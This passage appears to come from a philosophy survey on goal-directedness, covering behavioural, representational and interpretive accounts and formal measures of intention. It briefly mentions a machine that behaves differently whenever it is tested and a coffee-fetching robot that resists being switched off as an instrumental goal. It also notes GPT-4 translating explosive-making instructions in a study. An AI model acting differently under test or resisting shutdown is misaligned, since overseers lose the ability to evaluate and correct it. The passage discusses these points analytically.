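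A defender can adapt a modification that the philosopher David Lewis proposed for dispositions and require the cat to keep the relevant psychological and physical properties for long enough to act. This excludes the salmon, which changes what the cat wants. It doesn't help with Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey whose goal is to kill but which systematically misses slightly and only wounds its prey. Tugby suggests that the bird might miss because its prey regularly casts strange shadows that disorient it. Nothing inside the bird changes, and it persistently pursues and wounds its prey in every circumstance anyone is likely to consider, so the counterfactual test implies that its goal is to wound.

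Scheffler's example of a crouching cat raises the reverse problem. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go to it from any direction and around any chair in its way. The test therefore wrongly counts the cream as a goal of the crouching.

Andrew Woodfield, who did not defend the view, considered adding a clause about obstacles, so that behaviour is directed at an outcome if it would have ended in that outcome had there been no obstacles. The clause requires a definition of "obstacle", and nobody could list everything that might stop a cat from catching a mouse. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the clause means only that the outcome would occur if nothing prevented it. That is true of any outcome, even a stone in a field reaching the moon.

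These examples are not equally convincing. The bird in the story aims to kill by stipulation, and readers accept this because they know that birds of prey eat what they catch. Suppose instead that a drone pursues other drones and always damages one wing without destroying them. Unless we consult its designer, we seem to have little reason to insist that its real goal is destruction. A defender of the system-property view could reasonably say that the drone's goal is to damage wings, and that its designer wanted something else.

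The cream is a problem because a cat has many standing interests, and only one of them explains what it is doing now. The light-seeking vehicle responds to the world in only one way. It would follow a candle as readily as a lamp, so there is good reason to say that its target is the brightest light rather than any particular lamp. Counterfactuals are therefore a better guide to the goals of simple machines than to those of cats, and they will probably become less reliable as machines acquire more goals to switch between.

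### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby thinks the repeated failures of counterfactual definitions are a reason to reverse the order of explanation, though he does not claim to have proved that such a definition is impossible. On the system-property view, the cat has its goal because certain counterfactuals are true of it. Tugby instead explains the counterfactuals by a real property of the cat, that of being directed at catching a mouse. He regards this property as a power, like the power to dissolve that some philosophers attribute to salt, and holds that it cannot be reduced to statements about what would happen.

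The main attraction of explaining goal-directedness in terms of powers is that a power is directed at a particular result even if the result never occurs. Salt that stays in a sealed jar forever is still soluble. A nuclear pile above critical mass still has the power to produce a runaway chain reaction while boron rods absorb the radiation that would cause it. Similarly, a cat can be directed at catching a mouse even if no mouse appears, and a bird can be directed at killing even if shadows always spoil its aim. Tugby keeps plasticity and persistence as the criteria for which powers count as goal-directed. A power counts if a system can exercise it from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

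This explains how a system can have a definite goal that it never reaches. It also answers Tugby's question to his opponents about what makes the counterfactuals true. It is less helpful for deciding which goal a system has. Someone watching the cat would still have to work out, from what it does and would do, whether it has a power directed at mice or at birds.

Tugby's question also has a reductive answer for machines. The heating controller's sensor, stored number and wiring make it true that it would light the furnace at 18 °C, and an engineer can describe these in full without mentioning a goal. Tugby allows that a system's powers may be grounded in the lower-level powers of its parts, but he denies that this would reduce the system's powers to those of its parts. The disagreement is therefore about metaphysics and would not change any prediction about the furnace.

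Tugby also acknowledges that most powers might count as goal-directed if little plasticity and persistence is required, and that it is unclear whether the account covers impossible goals. Scientists searching for an element that does not exist are plainly directed at something, but it seems that nothing can have the power to do what cannot be done.

### Mistakes and markers

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) start from failure in *Mistakes in action*, arguing that goal-directed activities have a built-in standard of correctness. An action can fail by coming too early or too late, or by responding to the wrong thing. This distinguishes organisms from marbles, because, as Oderberg, Hill and colleagues argue in *Biological Mistakes*, atoms and inorganic molecules only do what physical law requires and so cannot make mistakes.

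Their main example is blood clotting, which no earlier account of goal-directedness had discussed. Its goal is to prevent dangerous loss of blood after an injury, but the platelets that start a clot cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein that the blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, meaning a physical sign that is distinct from the object or event that matters but reliably enough associated with it to guide action. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence when there is no injury. The platelets then mistakenly form a clot, which may block the artery.

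Markers of success also end actions. Nutrients from a meal can take hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would badly overeat. Animals stop eating partly because of feedback from the stretched stomach, which comes long before the tissues have enough.

The idea helps with Scheffler's cat. The cat may be responding to the smell of mice, which can linger after the mice have gone, so the cat can direct its behaviour at a mouse without receiving any signal from one. An experimenter could test this by removing the smell and seeing whether the cat leaves. Taking the cream out of the kitchen would presumably make no difference. This is better than waiting to see what the cat chases, because it tests what is keeping the cat there now.

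Hill and colleagues adapt Nagel's claim that if a part of a system has a function, the system must be directed to some goal to which the function contributes. They add that the part must work in an appropriate and timely way, and that the system's action must be accurate and effective. They use this approach to answer an objection that Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system persistently attacks the body's own cells. Matthen and Levy argued that Nagel would have to say that the immune system's goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the markers on the body's cells are indistinguishable from those of an infection.

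The reply is convincing for the immune system, but it requires knowing the goal before describing the mistake. Their definition of a marker includes the goal that the marker serves. They can take the goal for granted because they start with goals that an organism must meet to survive, such as getting enough food, and assume everyone agrees that organisms have them. A heating controller with an ice pack on its sensor also seems to make a mistake, since it heats a room that is already warm. But nothing about the controller's survival makes 20 °C the correct temperature. Whoever set the dial chose that standard, and the system-property view was meant to avoid relying on such people.

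### Measuring the two properties

If plasticity and persistence come in degrees, it should be possible to measure them. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose a formula for each. They measure persistence by counting how often a system moves toward its goal and correcting for the moves that it would make in that direction by chance:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

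Here *G* is the number of moves toward the goal (not Nagel's goal state), *N* is the total number of moves, and *R* is the proportion of moves that would be toward the goal if the system moved at random. A system that always moves toward the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. *R* depends on the surroundings. It is 0.5 on an open line, but 0.25 if only one of four equally available moves leads closer to the goal. A system that makes that move half the time has a persistence of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.33.

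To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea changed its usual definition. Even a random walker on a line or an unbounded plane will eventually reach any given point, so reaching a goal from different starting points is weak evidence of goal-directedness. They instead plot the length of a system's path against its starting distance from the goal, and divide 1 by the slope of the best-fitting line. If a vehicle travels 3 m to reach a lamp 2 m away, and 6 m to reach one 4 m away, the slope is 1.5 and its plasticity is about 0.67. A system that always took the shortest path would score 1.

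The two measures can diverge. Someone who zigzags toward a goal, gaining a little ground on nearly every step, has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly wanders but occasionally dashes a long way straight toward the goal has low persistence and high plasticity. Lee and McShea take this as evidence that goal-directedness may be two or more properties, whereas Nagel treated it as one.

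Lee and McShea tested the measures on the bacterium *E. coli*, using recordings of it swimming in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical increased steadily toward one end. The bacterium swims in straight runs, which are longer when the concentration is rising, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. They classified each half-second of movement as toward the higher concentration or away from it. In most of the channel, persistence was only about 0.04, meaning that about 52% of the moves were toward the higher concentration, but over many moves this slight bias is enough to bring the bacteria to the chemical.

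The scores compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Lee and McShea say explicitly that the scores cannot identify such systems or set a threshold for goal-directedness. The marble shows why, since in a bowl of thick syrup it would slide straight to the bottom without overshooting and score 1 for both persistence and plasticity. The bacterium scores only 0.04 for persistence. The measures also require the investigator to decide on the goal first, and they assume that the goal is external and fairly stable.

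### Testing a machine without opening it

The most useful feature of the system-property view is that an investigator can apply much of it to a machine without knowing its inner workings. As Tugby notes, the investigator suggests a possible goal, puts the machine in different situations and sees whether its behaviour changes in ways that still lead to that goal. This procedure also avoids circularity because it does not rely on the functions of the machine's parts, which on Nagel's account depend on the goal of the whole system.

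Such tests can distinguish between goals that normally coincide. When someone lights a fire near the living-room thermostat, the heating system compensates for changes in the thermostat's reading but not for changes in the cold study. Keeping the thermostat at a certain reading is therefore a better candidate for the system's goal than keeping the house warm. An investigator can reach that conclusion without knowing how the system is wired or what its installer wanted.

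The independence condition is harder to test from outside, because the investigator has to find the variable that compensates for disturbances and check whether it can vary separately. External tests can establish which outcome a machine keeps returning to and how large a disturbance it can overcome, but they may not show whether the machine is doing more than settling into an equilibrium.

Their results also hold only for situations that someone has tried or can safely extrapolate to. If a machine changed its behaviour whenever a test began, an investigator would learn about the goal it pursues during tests rather than the one it pursues otherwise. Similar concerns arise in research on AI agents, where developers want to detect objectives that nobody specified. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems in behavioural definitions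 of this kind, including that a recent measure gives unintuitive results in pathological cases.

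## The view that goal-directedness needs an inner representation or an intention

Scheffler's cat is a hard case for behavioural accounts because its crouching fits many goals. Many philosophers have therefore looked inside the system for a state that represents the goal. On this view, if a state of the cat's brain represents catching a mouse and is keeping the cat at the hole, then the cat's goal is to catch a mouse, even though it would also chase a bird or leave for a bowl of cream.

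An inner representation or intention can guide behaviour that fails, since it exists whether or not the system reaches the goal. It can also guide a search for something that does not exist. A salmon remembers the smell of the stream where it hatched, and the memory can lead it up the river after the stream has dried up. Okasha thinks such cases undermine any definition based on feedback alone. The salmon also had the memory before the journey began, so explaining the journey by the memory does not put a cause after its effect.

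Okasha adds that people often pursue something briefly and then give up or change their minds, so their behaviour may be neither persistent nor flexible. A man who takes up the guitar and stops after two lessons was still pursuing a goal during both. Okasha thinks we count such behaviour as goal-directed because it comes from a mental representation of the goal, not because it closely resembles the regulation of body temperature.

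Defenders of this view disagree about how closely the inner state must resemble a human purpose. The most permissive version requires only a stored goal that the system compares with its present state. Andrew Woodfield required a state that resembles wanting. The most demanding version would count only deliberate attempts to reach a goal, which Ernst Mayr treated as a separate category.

### Comparing a stored goal with the present state

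In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams gave a permissive account that requires an inner state representing the goal, feedback about the system's present state, and a causal link from that feedback to what the system does. Roger Faber defended a related view in 1984. Okasha now considers an inner representation of the goal the most promising candidate for what all goal-directed processes have in common. The representation need not be conscious, because cognitive scientists routinely attribute unconscious representations to parts of the brain. Okasha is unsure whether the account covers growth. A tadpole's development would qualify only if some state of its genes represented the adult frog, and whether genes represent anything is controversial.

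On this version, the delivery robot counts as goal-directed because it stores an address and compares it with its own position. The light-seeking vehicle does not, although the feedback view includes it. When the light is straight ahead, its two sensors give equal signals and it stops turning, but no part of the vehicle stores equal signals as a condition to be reached.

It also raises part of the cat problem again, this time about the cat's brain. The brain state that keeps the cat at the hole might represent a mouse, any small furry animal or just food. An investigator who decides between these by watching what satisfies the cat is relying on behaviour again. Okasha admits that it is difficult to say exactly what representing a goal involves, though he believes philosophers have made considerable progress on representation in general.

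### A state that resembles wanting

Woodfield (1976) tried to give a single account of how we describe people, animals and machines in terms of goals. He first considered an account without inner states. According to a review by Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983), he tested the idea that a goal is an action, such as eating or storing food, that flexible behaviour leads to and that normally benefits the animal. He rejected it because of an imaginary calf whose genetic abnormality makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail. Sucking the tail is the calf's goal, although it does the calf no good.

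Woodfield's own analysis starts from human action. If Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure an illness, he took it because he wanted to be cured and believed that the antibiotic would help. Counterexamples led Woodfield to add further steps. Peter's desire and belief must start and sustain a desire to take the antibiotic. That second desire and a belief that the time is right must together produce an inner state that controls the action. These steps exclude accidents, such as Peter wanting the cure so badly that his hands shake and a pill falls into his tea. His desire and belief would then cause him to swallow the pill, but he would not swallow it in order to be cured.

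Taken literally, this would exclude plants, simple animals and all machines. Woodfield avoided that result by also counting inner states analogous to desires and beliefs, but it is hard to say how close the analogy must be. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett compares two machines. A thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it warmer, and so closes the switch. The other machine, invented by Ned Block, sells a Coke for a dime, but once someone has inserted a nickel, it needs only one more. Block described its state after the first nickel as a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett sees no merit in this description, because the machine does nothing to get a nickel, whereas the thermostat does something that tends to make the room warmer.

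Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept Woodfield's analysis but think it stops too early, because desire and belief may be as hard to explain as goal-directed behaviour. Suppes doubts that the model of belief and desire is psychologically plausible. He suggests that anyone who extends a human model to other systems should show a formal similarity between them, much as anatomists compare the structure of eyes across species. Bennett's thermostat is a small step towards this, since one part responds to the temperature and another sets the target temperature.

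### Evolved programs and deliberate attempts

Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, thought that goal-directed behaviour needs a program but not, in general, anything like wanting. He defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it. Feedback makes the process more precise, but in his view goal-seeking is characterised by the mechanism that starts it. Hot iron cools to room temperature without a program, so it has an end point but no goal.

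Mayr called a program open if experience fills in part of it. A gosling, for example, hatches ready to follow something, and early experience determines what it follows, usually its parent. He called a program closed if the DNA contains complete instructions.

Mayr later treated deliberate behaviour separately. In *What Makes Biology Unique* (2004), he gave the examples of jays that bury acorns in autumn and find them again at the end of winter, and lionesses that split into two groups so that one can cut off the prey's escape. He had left such behaviour out of his 1992 article. In *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, he explained that he had long ignored it because it bothered him and he thought it was strictly human. Studies of animals changed his mind, and he came to associate purposive behaviour with having enough intelligence to plan.

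His examples are weaker evidence of planning than he suggested. A jay could bury acorns by instinct and find them with a good memory, and Okasha mentions hunting spiders whose detours look planned but follow a simple visual rule. However, the distinction does not depend on these examples. The gosling needs no idea of what following will achieve, whereas a lioness deliberately cutting off an escape must represent the escape she means to prevent.

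Mayr's treatment of machines is less consistent. In the 1970s he was willing to extend his term for program-guided behaviour to artefacts such as loaded dice, but he later decided that artefacts were only analogues of goal-directed organisms. By 2004 he required a genetic program. Yet he also wrote that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition, and he thought the programs of computer science and biology were largely equivalent. The delivery robot runs a program in this sense, so his later requirement excludes it because of its history rather than anything an investigator could find inside it.

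### Nagel's objections and Okasha's reply

Nagel rejected both approaches in his 1977 lectures. He complained that an account based on intention excludes machines, and argued that even Woodfield's analogies could not explain a tadpole's growth into a frog. He saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees that growth is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. A follower of Woodfield could accept this and conclude that growth is not goal-directed, but Nagel regarded the tadpole as a clear case of goal-directedness.

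Nagel argued against Mayr that a program is not sufficient for a goal. The knee-jerk reflex seems to be programmed, but it does not persist when obstructed, and few people would say it has a goal. He also thought that biologists could not reliably tell open programs from closed ones. Mayr replied that some reflexes do have goals. The eyelid, for example, closes to protect the eye when something approaches. He suggested that the knee jerk may be an irrelevant by-product of certain nerves, as heart sounds are a by-product of the heart. This reply is reasonable, but it requires a way to tell a program's goal from its by-products. Mayr relied on natural selection for this, and the robot's program did not evolve by natural selection.

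Nagel's main objection was that people judge whether a process is goal-directed without observing the program. Since he thought such judgements reliable, he concluded they must rest on behaviour, and he looked for a behavioural definition too. Okasha replies that how we detect goal-directedness does not settle what it is. Doctors recognised measles by its rash long before anyone had seen the virus, but the disease is the viral infection that causes the rash.

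This answers the objection but does not show that Mayr was right. Okasha rejects the evolved program because genes respond to their surroundings in ways that a fixed set of instructions would not, and he prefers representations partly for this reason. His reply also has the drawback that an observer may be unable to tell from a system's behaviour whether it has a goal. One torpedo might steer toward whichever side sounds louder, while another calculates the ship's bearing and compares it with a stored value. They could follow exactly the same course, but on the representation view only the second might have a goal.

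### Whether a set point is a representation

The heating controller compares its stored number with a temperature reading, and if someone changes the number from 20 to 18, it works toward 18. It therefore seems to meet the permissive account's requirements.

One doubt about whether a thermostat's set point is a representation is that a representation should be able to be wrong. A robot's map is wrong if it shows a closed bridge as open, but a set point of 20 °C is not wrong when the room is at 12 °C. The set point is more like an order than a report, since an order to shut the door is not false while the door is open. A goal may have to represent in this way, because a representation that was correct only once the goal had been reached would be wrong throughout the pursuit.

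It is harder to say exactly what the number stands for. Suppose the sensor ages and reads two degrees too low. The controller will then hold the room at 22 °C with its set point still at 20. It is failing if the number represents a room temperature of 20 °C, but succeeding if the number represents only a reading of 20. Nothing in the controller supports one description over the other, though the people who calibrated it would favour the first. There is more reason to say that the robot's goal concerns a place, and not just a certain signal, if it can check its arrival in several ways. For example, when its position signal indicates that it has reached number 12 but the sign on the door says 14, it can detect the conflict and keep looking.

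Representations of this kind may also be too common. Many older thermostats store no number. A metal strip bends as it cools until it touches a contact, and the dial sets the contact's position. If that position represents 20 °C, the length of the float arm in a toilet tank might equally represent a full tank. To exclude the toilet tank, one could require that a system use its representation for more than one purpose. The robot uses the address to list routes, predict journey times and recognise its destination, while the controller only compares its set point with the reading.

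A set point can therefore count as a minimal representation. It explains why the controller stops at one reading rather than another.

### What planning adds

A system can have a stored goal without choosing between ways of reaching it. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram tried to show how plans could be built from feedback loops. Their basic component was the test-operate-test-exit unit, or TOTE. The unit tests whether the system's present state matches a stored condition. If it doesn't, the unit operates to reduce the mismatch and tests again. Once the test succeeds, the unit exits and control passes to the next one.

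They used the example of hammering a nail. The carpenter tests whether the nail is flush with the wood and strikes it if it is not. If the nail sticks out 30 mm and each blow drives it in by 10 mm, the carpenter finds it flush on the fourth test, after three blows, and moves on. Each blow contains two smaller units, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down. Hammering can also be one operation in a larger unit, such as building a shelf. Nesting units in this way lets a system produce a long, orderly series of actions from simple loops, each with its own condition for stopping.

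The heating controller resembles a single unit that starts again whenever the room cools. But running nested units is not the same as planning, since a machine could hammer in thousands of nails this way without predicting what would happen if it used a screw. The nested units explain how the robot carries out its trip over the footbridge, corner by corner, but not why it chose the footbridge over the road, a choice that depended on predicted journey times. Miller and his colleagues recognised that behaviour also depends on what an organism knows about itself and the world, which they called the Image.

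They used "intention" for the unfinished parts of a plan already under way. For example, a carpenter who has struck a nail once intends to finish driving it in. This definition excludes the intention of a woman who has decided to fly to Lisbon next month but has not yet done anything about it.

### Intention as commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman made such intentions about the future central to his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. The woman's desire to go to Lisbon competes with her other desires, but once she intends to go, she treats the matter as settled and normally stops weighing it.

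Her intention then gives her new problems to solve, such as how to get to the airport, and rules out options that conflict with the trip. If she believes she can't both fly on Friday and attend a dinner at home that evening, she can't rationally intend to do both, though she can still want to. Bratman thought that people need intentions partly because they have limited time to deliberate, and partly to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions. For example, a friend can arrange to meet her in Lisbon only if she is unlikely to keep reconsidering the trip.

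The resistance to reconsideration has limits, since a cancelled flight would reopen the question. The delivery robot could have a similar commitment. Suppose it has just set off for the footbridge when new traffic data show that the road would be ten seconds faster. If it reconsidered its route only to save more than two minutes, and meanwhile booked a lift on the far side of the bridge, it would treat the choice of route much as Bratman describes.

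Bratman also distinguished what an agent intends from what it merely expects. He imagined one bomber pilot who intends to kill children to terrorise the enemy, and another who bombs a munitions factory knowing that the explosion will kill children in the school next door. Both expect the deaths, but only the first would have a reason to bomb sooner if the children were about to be evacuated.

### A formal test of intention

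Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned a similar distinction into a mathematical definition of intention. They point out that earlier computer models based on beliefs, desires and intentions usually treat intention as a basic concept and do not easily accommodate systems that learn from data. Their definition concerns the intention with which an agent acts, not Bratman's intentions for the future. An agent intended to cause an outcome by an action if another action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

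Suppose the delivery robot can take a 10-minute route past a charger or an 8-minute route without one. It values a charged battery as much as five minutes of travel. The longer route crosses cobblestones. The robot correctly predicts that its wheels will make a noise there but gives the noise no weight. Its scores for the two routes, in minutes, are as follows.

| | 10-minute route | 8-minute route |
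|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 − 10 = −5 | −8 |
| Charged battery guaranteed on both routes | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 8 = −3 |
| Noise guaranteed on both routes | 5 − 10 = −5 | −8 |

The robot chooses the 10-minute route because charging is worth more than two minutes to it, and how much more does not matter. If its battery were already charged, it would switch to the 8-minute route, so it intended to charge. If the noise were guaranteed on both routes, it would not change its choice, so it only foresaw the noise.

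The formal condition uses expected utility, which is the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative and *Y* a set of outcomes. The condition is

*EU*(π) ≤ *EU*(π′, with *Y* fixed as π would have made it)

In the example, this is −5 ≤ −3 for charging, which is true, and −5 ≤ −8 for the noise, which is false.

*Y* is a set because an agent may have several reasons. Suppose the robot can also collect a second parcel on the longer route, worth four minutes. The longer route now scores 5 + 4 − 10 = −1. Guaranteeing only the charge raises the shorter route's score to −3, and guaranteeing only the parcel raises it to −4, so neither would make the robot switch. Guaranteeing both raises it to 1, so the robot intended both outcomes. The definition excludes the noise because *Y* may include only outcomes needed to meet the condition.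 Ward and colleagues restrict circumstances in a similar way, so that an agent does not intend an outcome in circumstances where it would have happened by luck anyway.

The definition also covers means to an end. In one example, a robot whose task is to fetch coffee intentionally obtains beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before it has finished. The robot could skip any of these steps if its result were guaranteed anyway. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals.

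### Whether the test needs inner states

The definition just given depends on what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

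They also offer a purely behavioural version. An investigator fixes the outcome in the agent's actual surroundings and sees whether its policy changes, without knowing its beliefs or values. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, whatever the investigator changes, and departs from an alternative only for a strictly better result. For the charging robot, an investigator could charge the battery and see which route the robot took. The robot would have to know about the charge before choosing, because if it learned halfway that its battery was full, it might keep going out of commitment to its route, even though it had set out in order to charge.

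The two versions disagree when the robot is mistaken. Suppose workmen removed the charger last night and the map still shows it. The robot takes the longer route in order to charge, as the version based on its beliefs implies. But the battery will stay uncharged on either route. If the investigator guarantees that it will stay uncharged and the robot learns this, the robot switches to the shorter route, and the behavioural version implies that it had intended to leave its battery uncharged. If the robot does not learn this, it keeps to the longer route, and the behavioural version identifies no intention to charge. Either way, the behavioural version fails to identify the robot's purpose, and cases of this kind led philosophers to look for inner states.

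The behavioural version can also be too broad. If another heater keeps the room at 20 °C, the controller leaves the furnace off, so it might seem to have intended to warm the room. Defenders of the definition could answer that the controller's policy has not changed, because its policy is the rule linking readings to the gas valve. But when Ward and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4, they used a looser standard and counted a difference in the meaning of its answers as a change of policy. By a comparable standard, the controller meets the definition. The researchers acknowledge that the definition may apply to a very broad range of systems, and think it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

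The results of their tests can be hard to interpret. In one, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 behaved differently when the user already had the knowledge, so the test implied that it had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembled Louis. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful, in which case it may have taught the user intentionally. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what GPT-4 had represented when it produced the translation.

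## The view that goals are attributed by an observer

Asking what GPT-4 had represented when it wrote the translation treats its goal as a fact about its internal states. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argued that an observer can attribute beliefs and desires to a system without examining such states. On his view, a system has goals to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as pursuing those goals rationally. Predictive success is therefore his test of a good interpretation. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave no such test when they wrote in 1943 that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal.

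### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and history, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

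Suppose an observer knows that the delivery robot has a parcel for a certain address and a map that shows the footbridge as open. The observer predicts that the robot will head for the footbridge, and is right even if workmen closed it last night, because the observer has attributed a false belief to the robot along with a goal. An observer can therefore use the stance to explain searches for things that do not exist, such as a missing pin or a stream that has dried up. The stance also helps the observer identify the goal of Scheffler's cat. The cat likes cream as well as mice, but it has no reason to believe there is cream behind the wall, so only the desire for mice explains why it is crouching there.

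On this view, an observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system based on its behaviour and circumstances. The forum post *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* points out that this differs from behaviourism, which tries to do without beliefs and desires. Knowledge of a system's internal structure is still useful, and may be the only practical way to find out what it would do in untested situations.

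Dennett thought the stance worked on clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best path to the ground. But he rejected the interpretation of a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, because it adds no predictive power. We already know that the lectern will stay put, and we choose its beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing a goal to the marble in the bowl doesn't improve prediction either. Anyone who knows that marbles roll downhill can predict its return to the bottom, and a physicist can also predict how far it will overshoot.

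Dennett drew no sharp line between simple and sophisticated systems. A basic thermostat has states that resemble beliefs about a room, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank, so there is little reason to say those states are about heat. He imagined giving it, step by step, an eye that can recognise shivering people, some geography from which it can infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and there would be more reason to say its states are about the warmth of this particular room.

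### Whether attributed goals are real

If having a goal depends on an observer's success at prediction, goals may seem to be useful fictions. Dennett's early work invited this criticism. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich quotes a passage in which Dennett wanted such matters "settled pragmatically, without reference to whether the object really has beliefs". An engineer can understand a thermostat without attributing a goal to it. Robert Nozick suggested that Martians with a far better grasp of physics might understand people in the same way. It would be odd if people stopped having beliefs and goals when such a Martian observed them.

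Dennett replied that an observer is free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective". He imagined Martians who can predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while telephoning an order for 500 shares. They would still miss a pattern if they did not see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. The pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

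In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. A pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form black and white bars, each ten dots wide, except for nine dots of the wrong colour, someone could instead transmit the rule for the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position takes about ten bits, so the total is about 90 bits plus the length of the rule. No such saving is possible for a random picture. The shorter description of the bars is available even if nobody has thought of it.

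Attributing goals can greatly shorten a description of a system's behaviour. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule, and in principle a vast arrangement of cells could run a chess program. An observer predicting the program's behaviour cell by cell would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognised the program could instead predict that White will make the best move available. This prediction is less certain, because the program may play badly, but a person could make it in their head.

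Dennett accepted that two different patterns can be equally real. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on what Ella will do, using different interpretations of her beliefs and desires. They usually agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Each may win some of the bets on which they disagree, and both may make money in the long run. Dennett held that there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs, even if she does kill herself, and that the choice between them is up to the observer.

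His reply defeats the charge that observers simply invent goals, since an observer who interprets a system badly loses money. But it does not guarantee that every question about a system's goal has an answer. The lack of an answer seems acceptable for a thermostat, but less so for the driver in Taylor's objection, who apparently knows whether he means to brake before anyone could tell from his driving.

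### Turning the stance into a number

To measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, an investigator needs a model of how something pursuing that goal would behave, including how often it would make mistakes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, used a noisy optimiser. They express the candidate goal as a utility function, *U*, which gives each outcome a number. In the simplest case, a system faces a situation *s* and makes one choice. The noisy optimiser chooses action *a* with probability

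π_β(*a* | *s*) = e^(β*U*(*s*,*a*)) / Σ e^(β*U*(*s*,*a*′))

Here *U*(*s*,*a*) is the expected utility of the action, and the sum covers all the available actions *a*′. If β is 0, the optimiser chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more often. This way of choosing is the most random of all those that reach a given average utility, so it adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. Entropy measures randomness, so MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

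The score compares this model with random guessing among the *n* available actions:

score = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

The average covers the system's actual choices. For a series of choices, the measure adds up the terms for each choice. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

Suppose the heating controller finds the room too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and can either run the furnace or leave it off. Let a correct action have a utility of 1 and a wrong one −1. The noisy optimiser then acts correctly with probability *q* = 1/(1 + e^(−2β)). If the real system acts correctly with probability *p*, the average logarithm is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69, so the score is

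ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A controller that always acts correctly scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Suppose the delivery robot chooses between the footbridge and the road, depending on whether the bridge is crowded or clear. It plans by simulating a few trips with random delays, and it picks the slower route 10% of the time. For *p* = 0.9, the two terms after ln 2 are −0.095 and −0.230, so the robot scores about 0.37 nats.

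| System | Correct choices | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Heating controller | 100% | 0.69 |
| Delivery robot | 90% | 0.37 |
| Controller that always runs the furnace | 50% | 0 |
| Controller with its wires reversed | 0% | 0.69 |

The controller scores higher than the robot, although only the robot compares predicted results before it acts. The score measures only how well the behaviour fits a goal, so it cannot be used to tell which kind of system produced the behaviour.

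The last row of the table follows from letting β be negative, which produces an optimiser that seeks the worst outcome. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They also suggest a simple change that would give such systems a negative score.

The measure can allow for mistaken beliefs, as Dennett's observer does. Suppose the robot reliably follows a map that is out of date one day in ten, so it takes the wrong route on those days. If the investigator models the robot's choice as depending on the map and not on the bridge itself, following the map is the best choice available to it, and it scores 0.69. To make this allowance, the investigator has to know what information the robot uses.

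### What the score depends on

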